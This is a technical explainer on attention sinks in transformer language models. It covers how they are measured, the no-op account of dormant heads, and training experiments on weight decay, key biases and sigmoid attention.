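# Attention sinks on initial tokens and how they depend on the positional scheme

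## Terms and first observations

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from most later positions in a text, whatever the token means. Sinks occur in transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and the usual place for one is the very first token of the input. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence token there, the BOS token, which stands for no word at all. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, almost 80% of the attention goes to this token, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

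*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and connects sinks with practical matters such as how models handle long inputs, how hard it is to store their numbers at low precision, and how hard it is to interpret their attention patterns. Sinks also raise a puzzle about position, because a model can favour the first token only if something in the computation marks that token as first, and transformers encode position in several quite different ways.

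### What one attention head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. It first turns each token into a vector, called the token's embedding. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. We write $h_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, counting from 1.

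A layer has two parts. A set of attention heads moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then works on each position separately, applying a linear map, a simple nonlinear function and a second linear map. In most large models both parts read a normalised copy of the residual stream. The Llama models use a form of layer normalisation that divides the vector by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$:

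$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_r h_r^2}}$$

The direction of $h$ thus reaches the head, while its length drops out.

Each head has learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn the normalised vector into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = \mathrm{LN}(h_i)W_Q, \qquad k_i = \mathrm{LN}(h_i)W_K, \qquad v_i = \mathrm{LN}(h_i)W_V$$

The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together determine how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and the value is what it takes. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$, gives a logit $s_{ij}$. A softmax then turns the logits into attention weights $A_{ij}$ by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, mapped back to the size of the residual stream by a fourth matrix $W_O$:

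$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to $h_i$, feeds a normalised copy of the result to the MLP, and adds the MLP's output to that result.

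In any model with a causal mask and a softmax, the attention weights in each row are positive and sum to one, so a head must assign a full unit of attention even when no earlier token is relevant. The first position can attend only to itself, so $A_{11} = 1$ in every head of every layer.

### Four ways to encode position

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ does not by itself depend on the positions of the two tokens. Positional schemes add this information by changing either the vector that starts the residual stream or the logit. In the table below, $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$.

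| Scheme | Start of the residual stream | Attention logit $s_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | $e_i$ | $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ |
| Absolute position embedding | $e_i + p_i$ | $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ |
| ALiBi | $e_i$ | $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h} - m\,(i-j)$ |
| Rotary encoding (RoPE) | $e_i$ | $(q_i R_i) \cdot (k_j R_j) / \sqrt{d_h}$ |

In a model with no positional encoding (NoPE), only the causal mask distinguishes one position from another.

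An absolute position embedding gives each position its own vector $p_i$ and adds it to the token embedding before the first layer. The original transformer computed $p_i$ from sines and cosines of $i$ at a range of frequencies, while GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) learns a table of these vectors during training. In both cases, the position vector is added only once, at the input, and the residual stream carries it to later layers mixed with other information.

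ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") subtracts a penalty $m(i-j)$ from the logit, where $i-j$ is the distance and the slope $m$ is fixed in advance for each head. With $H$ heads, head $h$ has $m = 2^{-8h/H}$, so eight heads have slopes 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. At a distance of ten tokens, the steepest of these slopes gives a penalty of 5, which multiplies the weight before normalisation by about 0.007. The gentlest gives a penalty of 0.04, which multiplies it by about 0.96.

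Rotary encoding, the most common choice in current models, rotates queries and keys. It groups the coordinates of a head into pairs and turns pair number $r$ through the angle $i\,\omega_r$ at position $i$, with $\omega_r = 10000^{-2(r-1)/d_h}$ in the standard version. The matrix $R_i$ in the table collects these rotations. Suppose that in one pair the query has length $a$ and the key length $b$, with an angle $\varphi$ between them before rotation. After rotation the pair contributes

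$$a\,b\,\cos\big(\varphi + (i-j)\,\omega_r\big)$$

to the dot product. The separate positions have cancelled and only their difference remains. The first pair turns by one radian per token and the last by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian, so some pairs react to a shift of a single token and others hardly change over thousands. Rotation leaves lengths alone, and it does not touch the values.

### The sink rate

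A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, too many to inspect by eye. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the measure that most later work uses. For a sequence of $T$ tokens they take, in each head, the average attention that position $k$ receives from itself and all later positions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}$$

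The sink rate at position $k$ is the share of all heads in the model whose $\alpha_k$ exceeds a threshold, normally 0.3. Gu and colleagues found no principled way to choose the threshold and settled on 0.3 because it is fairly strict and is less sensitive to sequence length than higher values are. A sink head is a head that sends most of its attention to a sink on typical input.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Here is a made-up head on four tokens, with one row for each query and one column for each key:

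| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | | | |
| Query 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| Query 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Query 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row could come from logits of 1.95, 0, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 1, 1 and 1, and dividing by the sum of 10 gives the weights, so a modest lead in the logit gives the first position 70% of the attention. The first column averages $(1 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7)/4 = 0.775$, well over the threshold. The second column has three entries and averages 0.2, and the third and fourth average 0.1 each, so this head has a sink only at position 1.

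Unfortunately, on four tokens almost any head would pass. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first key 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in turn, which averages 0.52. A head that always attends to the previous token has a first column of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which averages 0.5. Neither favours the first token in any interesting sense. Longer sequences separate the three:

| Head | $\alpha_1$ at $T=4$ | $\alpha_1$ at $T=64$ | $\alpha_1$ at $T=1024$ |
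|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to the first token | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| Even attention | 0.521 | 0.074 | 0.007 |
| Previous token | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

If these three heads were the whole model, its sink rate would be 100% at four tokens and 33% at 64.

Sequence length affects the average attention to the first token in two ways. The forced entry $A_{11}=1$ contributes $1/T$ to the average whatever the head does, and early queries have few keys among which to divide their attention. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) makes the second point more generally. The weights of a query at position $i$ average $1/i$, so they clear a fixed threshold more easily in a short sequence. Length alone can therefore change whether a head near the threshold counts as having a sink. If every query after the first gives the first token 28% of its attention, $\alpha_1$ is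 0.3025 at 32 tokens and 0.291 at 64, and the head counts as having a sink only in the shorter text. In trained models, Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as sequences grow, more visibly at stricter thresholds, and they recommend comparing models at one fixed length, such as 64 tokens.

Other measures handle length differently. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, drop the threshold and the first query and report the plain average, which they call sink mass. They compare it with an even share of $1/T$ and conclude that a value of 0.5 at 160 tokens is about eighty times the even share. That baseline is too low for a model with a causal mask, where the even share for query $i$ is $1/i$. Averaging $1/i$ over queries 2 to 160 gives 0.029, so the ratio is about seventeen, which is still a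 strong sink. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, compute the even share correctly and also leave out the first sixteen queries, which lowers it from 0.074 to 0.028 at 64 tokens.

A rate and a mass are also not interchangeable. If the first token receives 47% of attention on average, the share of heads that give it more than 30% could be anywhere from about a quarter to all of them.

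### Null attention and StreamingLLM

Researchers noticed the pattern in 2019, four years before it got its present name. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* displayed all the heads of GPT-2 side by side and showed that many put all their attention on the first token. It interpreted this as a "null pattern", which a head produces when the linguistic property it responds to is missing from the text, and suggested that a dedicated null position might make models easier to understand. Researchers studying BERT, an earlier model without a causal mask, saw heads attend to its separator token in a similar way.

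Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured attention to the first token in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using sentences from English Wikipedia. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. The sentences were short, about 28 tokens, but uniform attention at that length would give the first token only about 14%. Heads in the lowest layers gave it little attention. Vig and Belinkov called attention to the first token "null attention" and filtered it out before studying how the heads relate to grammar, because they considered it uninformative.

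The term "attention sink" comes from efforts to limit the cache in which a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which grows with every token the model generates. Window attention limits the cache by keeping only the most recent entries. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that this method fails as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four and the latest 1,020.

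Their explanation follows from the softmax. The first token's exponential makes up most of the denominator, so removing it inflates every other weight. In the last row of the four-token example, discarding key 1 raises each remaining weight from 0.1 to 0.33, so the head writes more than three times as much of those values into the residual stream as it did in training.

Removing the first tokens hurt some models much more than others. In a second test, with a cache of 2,048 tokens, it raised MPT-7B's perplexity from 15 to 460 but Falcon-7B's only from 12 to 18. Restoring a single initial token was enough for both. Llama-2-7B needed about four, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its training data. Llama-2's developers inserted a start token before cutting the text into chunks, so most training sequences began with a more or less random token. To support this explanation, Xiao and colleagues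 trained 160-million-parameter models from scratch. A model trained with a special learned token at the start of every sample needed only that initial token in its cache, while the ordinary model needed two or more to reach its best perplexity.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the first tokens matters. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5.60, nearly as good as with the original tokens, and they concluded that position matters more than meaning. The result shows that the model doesn't need the opening words of the book. It is weaker evidence for the role of position itself, because later work cited by Gu and colleagues also found sinks on line breaks and full stops in the middle of texts. Xiao and colleagues' practical method, StreamingLLM, doesn't depend on which explanation is right. It keeps a few initial tokens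 plus a moving window of recent ones, needs no retraining, and ran stably on texts of up to four million tokens.

### How common sinks are now

Attention sinks also appear in models newer than GPT-2 and Llama 2. On natural text, Gu and colleagues measured a first-token sink rate of 77% in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama-2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in Llama-3-8B. When they gave the models random tokens instead of text, the rates were still between 70% and 91%, which fits the idea that a sink does not depend on the text's meaning. They found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters.

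Increasing model size seems to strengthen sinks, at least within one family. Barbero and colleagues raised the sink threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 and still counted 46% of heads as sinks in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model, which has 16,128 heads.

Measurements from autumn 2026 agree. Kiya and colleagues report rates of 93% to 99% for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, all with a BOS token and 64 tokens of text. Yang and Song looked for the first layer with a sink in eight models, several of them newer. They counted a layer if at least half of its heads passed the 0.3 threshold. In Qwen3-8B, all 500 test prompts of 256 tokens met this criterion in at least one layer. The pattern was less regular in Qwen3.6-27B. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and the sink appeared and disappeared from one of these layers to the next. At 64 tokens, 45 of 50 prompts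 met the criterion in at least one layer, but at 256 tokens only 27 did.

Some designers now build the sink into the architecture. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has an extra learned logit in each softmax that corresponds to no token, so attention assigned to it contributes nothing to the output. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that 34% to 48% of the model's attention goes to this logit, which means the surplus attention has moved rather than disappeared. An extra logit may not replace the first-token sink in every head. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model with first-token sinks in many heads. When its developers added an extra logit, the logit absorbed the attention in some heads, but the first token kept it in others. They left the logit out of the final design.

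Gating has a larger reported effect. A gate multiplies the head's output by a factor that depends on the input and can be close to zero, so the head can output almost nothing without a sink. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Qiu and colleagues in which gating cut first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model. Gating did not reproduce that effect in Rizwan and colleagues' own trials, which used models of about one million parameters. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with a one-million-token context window, combines such gates with layers that don't use softmax. Its developers have published benchmark scores but no measurements of its sinks.

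## How a head does nothing by attending to one token

Many attention heads have a narrow function, such as linking the object of a sentence to its verb, and have nothing useful to add at most positions in a text. The softmax still makes the attention weights sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of its value vectors. If almost all the weight falls on one token with a very short value vector, that average is close to zero and the residual stream hardly changes. Researchers call this a no-op, after the processor instruction that does nothing. The term also covers an output that is constant instead of zero.

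A head could also get a small average by spreading its attention evenly and letting the values cancel. For $n$ value vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the average has length $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.58 for three tokens and 0.03 for a thousand. Cancellation works less well when the vectors have something in common. If every pair has cosine $c$, the length of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

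and it approaches $\sqrt{c}$ however long the text becomes. With $c = 0.1$ it never drops below 0.31. The average also differs from text to text, so the head would add noise.

Once attention concentrates on a single token, cancellation can do little, and the token's value has to be small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give an exact bound. Suppose a sink $s$ receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

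$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The sink's contribution equals the output minus the other tokens' contribution. The output has length at most $\delta$ and the other tokens' contribution has length at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so dividing the sum of these limits by the sink's weight gives the bound. With 95% of the attention on the sink, a longest value vector of length 1 and an output of length 0.05, the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.11.

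### A short key at a small angle

The small value makes the attention harmless, but the sink also needs a key that attracts it. Gu and colleagues examined this in LLaMA3-8B. From an early layer onwards, the first token's residual stream is far longer than that of other tokens, yet its keys and values are much shorter than average. A short key looks like a handicap, because the logit is a product of lengths and a cosine:

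$$s_{i1} = \frac{\|q_i\|\,\|k_1\|\,\cos(q_i, k_1)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Gu and colleagues found that the product of the query and key lengths was comparatively small for the first token, but the cosine of the angle between them was much larger than for other tokens. The high logit therefore comes from the angle. In an invented example, a head has dimension 128 and a query has length 15. An ordinary key of length 15 with a cosine of 0.1 gets a logit of 2.0. A first-token key of length 6 with a cosine of 0.7 gets a logit of 5.6, so it receives about 36 times as much attention as the ordinary key.

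One key can lie at a small angle to most queries only if those queries share a direction. According to *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026), the matrix $W_Q$ turns the queries of ordinary tokens towards the sink's key, while $W_K$ keeps that key apart from the others. $W_V$ maps the sink's vector almost to zero. Because the three matrices are separate, the same vector can have a key that lies close to most queries in angle and a value near zero.

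The sink's logit doesn't have to be large in absolute terms, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) averaged the logits over the heads of each layer in LLaMA2-7B. Many of the average logits between ordinary tokens were negative, while those for the sinks were slightly positive. The sink's logit also varies little from query to query. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) appended 128 random tokens, one at a time, to a short text and recorded the logits in layer 24 of OLMo-7B. The logits on the first token and on the full stop, which was also a sink, varied much less than those on other tokens. A nearly constant logit works as a threshold that another token's logit has to exceed before the head does anything else.

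*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the sink's value vector is typically three to ten times shorter than others in the same head. This shortness seems to affect where a sink forms. When Gu and colleagues paired a key bias (a fixed key that belongs to no token) with a large fixed value, attention moved away from that key.

### A head switching on

The following invented head has four tokens to attend to. Token 1 is the sink, and its value vector has length 0.1, while the others have length 1. No token matches the query in the first text, but token 4 matches it in the second.

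| Token | Value length | Logit, no match | Weight, no match | Logit, match | Weight, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sink) | 0.1 | 4 | 0.948 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.017 | 8 | 0.981 |

Without a match, the exponentials are 54.6, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 57.6. The sink contributes $0.948 \times 0.1 = 0.095$ and each other token contributes 0.017. If the value vectors are at right angles, the length of the output is the square root of the sum of the squares of these contributions, which is 0.10 ignoring the final matrix $W_O$. With a match, token 4 has an exponential of 2,981 and gets 98% of the attention. The output then has length 0.98, nearly ten times as long, although the sink's key and value are unchanged.

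Removing token 1, the sink, changes the output most when there is no match. The other three tokens then get a third of the attention each, and the output grows from 0.10 to 0.58. With a match, it grows only from 0.98 to 1.00. Without the sink, then, the head writes an average of irrelevant tokens at positions where it should do nothing.

Raising the matching logit gradually shows the threshold. Token 4 receives 12% of the attention when the logit is 2, 49% when it is 4, and 88% when it is 6. In a longer text, a sink needs a higher logit to receive the same share. With a thousand ordinary tokens at logit 0, a sink at logit 4 receives only 5% of the attention, and it would need a logit of almost 10 to receive 95%. Barbero and colleagues therefore warn that sharp attention patterns like this eventually disperse as the context grows.

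### The apostrophe head and Bigram-Backcopy

A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, behaves much like the invented one. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found that it responds to an apostrophe immediately before the current token. When the BOS token is followed by "I", an apostrophe and "m", the head attends to the apostrophe from "m" and to the BOS token from everywhere else. In their 2025 paper on the first token, Barbero and colleagues describe the head as an if-else statement and report that, in their example, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore writes very little by default, which they call an approximate no-op, and much more when an apostrophe comes just before the current token.

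Nobody chose what the apostrophe head does, so we can only infer when it should be off. Guo and colleagues avoided this uncertainty with a toy task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence starts with a BOS token. Each character after that is usually drawn at random, using fixed probabilities that depend only on the current character and were estimated from Shakespeare. The exception is when the current character is one of three triggers, "t", "e" or the space. The next character then copies the one before the trigger, so "h" and then "e" must lead to another "h".

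A transformer with one layer, one attention head and an MLP was trained on two tasks. At a trigger character it had to copy the character before the trigger, and at any other character it had to predict the next one from a probability table. The table needs only the current character, which the MLP already has, whereas copying needs the previous character, which only attention can fetch. In the trained model, the head attends to the preceding character from a trigger and to the BOS token from any other character. The BOS token has the shortest value vector in the paper's example. Setting the head's output to zero ruined the copying but didn't affect the table predictions. Zeroing the MLP's output pushed the table predictions close to chance, while copying remained clearly better than guessing.

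Guo and colleagues call a head active when it adds a substantial value to the residual stream and dormant when it attends to the sink and adds little. A head can switch between the two from one token to the next, as in the toy task, or depending on the kind of text. They give the example of head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B (counting from zero), which attends widely in GitHub code but mainly to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Zeroing its output raised the loss substantially on code but barely changed it on Wikipedia, so a test on Wikipedia alone would suggest that the model does not need the head.

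Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax head cannot do one version of this kind of task without a sink. In that version, an attention layer must output the average of all tokens after the BOS token when it reaches a trigger, and zero everywhere else. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, a single layer whose worst-case error is low enough must, with high probability, give the BOS token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at every non-trigger position.

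The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary token kept a fixed share of the attention at a position where the output must be zero. The value matrix would then have to shrink that token's vector almost to nothing. But the layer must output the same token's content at the trigger, and it can't recover what the value matrix has removed. This conflict doesn't arise for the BOS token, which is the only token without content to preserve.

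The theorem depends on the softmax. Ran-Milo constructed a layer with ReLU attention that solves the task without attending to the BOS token. ReLU attention sets negative logits to zero and does not make the weights sum to one. Gu and colleagues also found almost no sinks in models trained with unnormalised sigmoid attention. The result is weaker for models with several layers, because it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one position. The task also requires an output of zero and supplies a BOS token without content, whereas a real model might work with a small error or use some other token.

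### Early evidence from BERT

The no-op account began with the separator tokens in BERT, not with the first token. BERT reads text in both directions, and its input has a separator after each of two passages. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured attention in the 144 heads of BERT's base version on 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia text, most of them 128 tokens long. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If attention were divided evenly, two tokens out of 128 would together get about 1.6%.

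Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to a separator is a no-op, used when a head's function does not apply. For example, head 10 of layer 8 picks out the right verb for 87% of direct objects, but in that head most words that are not nouns attend to a separator. Another explanation was that a separator collects a summary of its passage for other heads to read. If so, heads should attend broadly over the passage when they process the separator. Clark and colleagues found that they instead give over 90% of their attention to the two separators, so the separators collect hardly anything from the passage.

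They then calculated how strongly BERT's training loss responds to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5, where attention to the separators becomes high, this gradient is very small for the separators. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot \big(v_j W_O\big)$$

if the other weights stay fixed. It can be small because the value $v_j$ is short, or because its direction has little effect on the loss. The gradient alone can't separate these possibilities, and it describes small changes only, not the removal of a token. A later measurement helps with the first point. Su and colleagues credit *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) with showing that the separator's value output in BERT is in fact close to zero.

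### How close the output is to zero

Even a short value vector adds something to a head's output. When a text begins with the BOS token, that token attends only to itself, so its value in each head is the same for every text. A dormant head therefore adds nearly the same vector at every position. Sun and colleagues showed this in LLaMA2-7B with the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." They split the attention output into the part from the two sinks, "Summer" and the first full stop, and the part from all other tokens. The sink part was almost identical at every position and very similar for other inputs. It acts like a bias, the constant that many neural network layers add to their output. Later layers are trained with this constant present, so it can affect their computation without carrying information about the text.

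The direction of the vector a head takes from the sink matters as well as its length. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), Cancedda argues that this vector should disturb the next-token prediction as little as possible. Even a fairly long vector can have little effect if it points in a direction that hardly affects the prediction.

Some sinks seem to cancel the small contributions that other tokens make to a head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* found that the sink's value points slightly against ordinary values, which are roughly at right angles to one another or somewhat aligned. If the three ordinary values in the worked example all pointed the same way, they would together add 0.052 to the output when there is no match. A sink value of length 0.055 in the opposite direction, with a weight of 0.948, would cancel that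 exactly. A head that gives other tokens some attention can therefore need a nonzero sink value to output zero. Fesser and colleagues' bound allows an output of zero only for sink values up to this length. *Contribution Weights* (2026) tested the effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by setting the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30. In heads with small outputs, the outputs then moved into the range of directions that ordinary values occupy. This supports cancellation inside the head, although changing a small output need not alter the model's predictions.

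Some evidence also suggests that the shared direction affects performance. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that combine text with other inputs, such as sound. Rotating each head's output towards the sink's value, without changing the output's length, consistently improved the models' results.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector, unlike a no-op, can dominate a head's output at many positions. Fesser and colleagues found both no-op sinks and what they call broadcasting sinks in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2-G, the "giant" version of DINOv2, the no-op sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The broadcasting sinks had value vectors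 of normal length and sent nearly the same vector to every patch. Zeroing the value of a no-op sink made little difference to the final representations, but giving it an ordinary value disrupted them. Broadcasting sinks, by contrast, were sensitive to having their contribution removed. The two kinds have similar attention maps, so a map alone can't establish that a head is doing nothing. In a language model with a causal mask, however, the BOS token can't gather information from later text, so it can only broadcast a constant.

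The most direct test is to remove heads and see whether the model gets worse. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and found that removing those with the most attention on the BOS token had very little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) zeroed groups of heads in 14 models. They chose the heads separately for each input, so a head could count as inactive in one text and active in another. They compared 12 ways of choosing heads to see how many they could remove while keeping MMLU accuracy within one percentage point of the original.

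| Model | Heads removed, chosen by attention to the first token | Heads removed, best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The best method for most models was to choose heads whose outputs were small compared with others in the same layer. These shares are far below the sink rates of over 90% in similar models. Part of the gap comes from the threshold, since a head that gives the first token 40% of its attention counts towards the sink rate but still gives 60% to other tokens. The test may also contribute to the gap, because zeroing a head removes any constant it adds. A head with a large constant output would therefore look active even if it carried no information about the text. Replacing each head's output with its average over many texts would distinguish heads that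 only add a constant from heads whose output depends on the text.

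## Why training produces sinks

A sink lets an attention head add little to the output, but that does not explain why gradient descent produces sinks in almost every large language model. Some explanations attribute them to the softmax, which forces each head's attention weights to sum to one. Others attribute them to the damage that too much mixing between tokens could do in a deep model, or to heads that need only nearby words. Most of the evidence comes from training models from scratch and changing one setting at a time.

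### When sinks appear

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama 2-style models with 10 layers, 8 heads per layer and about 60 million non-embedding parameters. Their standard run took 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, so the model saw its data about four times. The trained model had a first-token sink rate of 18.18%, which is low compared with the rates above 90% in many large models but high enough to show whether a change adds or removes sinks.

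The sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became more common after that. A lower learning rate delayed them and left fewer at the end, even when the models trained for more steps to compensate. Batch size had no effect. When Gu and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed but cut the training data in stages to as little as 50 million tokens, the sinks disappeared. Models trained on so little text overfit, but the researchers concluded from further tests that overfitting did not cause the disappearance.

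Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, had an uneven effect:

| Weight decay | 0 | 0.1 (standard) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token sink rate | 15.2% | 18.2% | 41.1% | 37.7% | 6.1% | 0.01% |
| Validation loss | 3.72 | 3.73 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 4.23 | 5.24 |

Sinks form even without weight decay, and a moderate amount of it more than doubles them while slightly raising the loss. The strongest settings damage the model so badly that it hardly forms sinks at all.

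Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran similar tests in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), using models with 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Their "sink ratio" counts a head if any position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average, so it includes sinks beyond the first token. The standard model had a sink ratio of 46.0%. Changing the learning rate to a quarter of the standard rate gave 18.6%, doubling it gave 51.5%, and quadrupling it gave 39.2%. Turning weight decay off lowered the ratio to 33.8%, and doubling the training data raised it to 63.3%.

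The paper treats the sink ratio as a rough sign of healthy optimisation, since most settings that harmed the model also reduced its sinks. But without learning rate decay, the ratio rose to 56.8% even though perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7.

Training data also influence which token becomes the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the first-token sink rate rose to 27.03%. With two random tokens at the start, the sink moved to the second, which had a rate of 14.08% against 1.98% for the first. A fixed token kept in second or third place throughout training became the sink. In another run, the first five tokens formed a prefix that the model did not have to predict, and sinks appeared among all five. A token other than the first can therefore become the sink if it is reliably present and carries little information about the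 text.

### Key biases and sigmoid attention

If a head needs somewhere to put surplus attention, an artificial place should serve as well as the first token. Gu and colleagues tested this with a key bias $k^*$ and a value $v^*$, learned separately for each head. The head's output, before the final matrix $W_O$, becomes

$$\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_h}}\;v^* + \sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{e^{q_i\cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_h}} + \sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

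The most informative version fixes $v^*$ at zero. The bias then adds nothing to the numerator and enlarges the denominator, so it can only scale down the head's output.

| Added to each head | Sink rate on the addition | Sink rate on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Key bias and learned value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
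| Key bias with zero value | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Value bias only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The learned token in the second row is an input to the whole model, but it always comes first, so it gives every head a constant key and value. Every addition that included a key took over all or nearly all of the sink. A value bias, which adds a constant vector to the head's output without competing for attention, left the first-token sink nearly as common as before. This counts against the idea that heads attend to the first token mainly because it supplies a useful constant.

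About four times as many heads used the key bias as had used the first token in the ordinary model. Many heads without a sink will evidently use one if it is available. The benefit is small, since the loss fell by only 0.01.

The bias is less likely to act as a sink when attending to it adds a larger vector to the attention output. Gu and colleagues fixed $v^*$ to a vector with a single nonzero coordinate and varied its length. The bias had a sink rate of 70.0% at length 1, 44.4% at length 5, and 1.5% at length 20. At length 20, the first token was a sink again, with a rate of 25.9%.

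These experiments supply a better sink but keep the softmax. Gu and colleagues also replaced the softmax with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately as $1/(1+e^{-s_{ij}})$, so a head can give every token a weight close to zero. For example, the weights of a thousand tokens at logit −10 add up to about 0.05. To compare these heads with softmax heads, Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their sum before applying the 0.3 threshold.

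| Attention weights | Sum fixed at one | First-token sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by their sum | yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |

The third row shows that the sigmoid function doesn't prevent sinks by itself, because they return once the weights have to sum to one. Another variant allowed negative weights, and its sink rate stayed at 0.19% even with a form of normalisation, though its loss was worse at 3.85. Sinks thus seem to depend on weights that are both positive and tied to a fixed total. Unnormalised sigmoid attention also reduced sinks in models with a billion parameters, where the sink rate fell from 45.11% to 2.46% and the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

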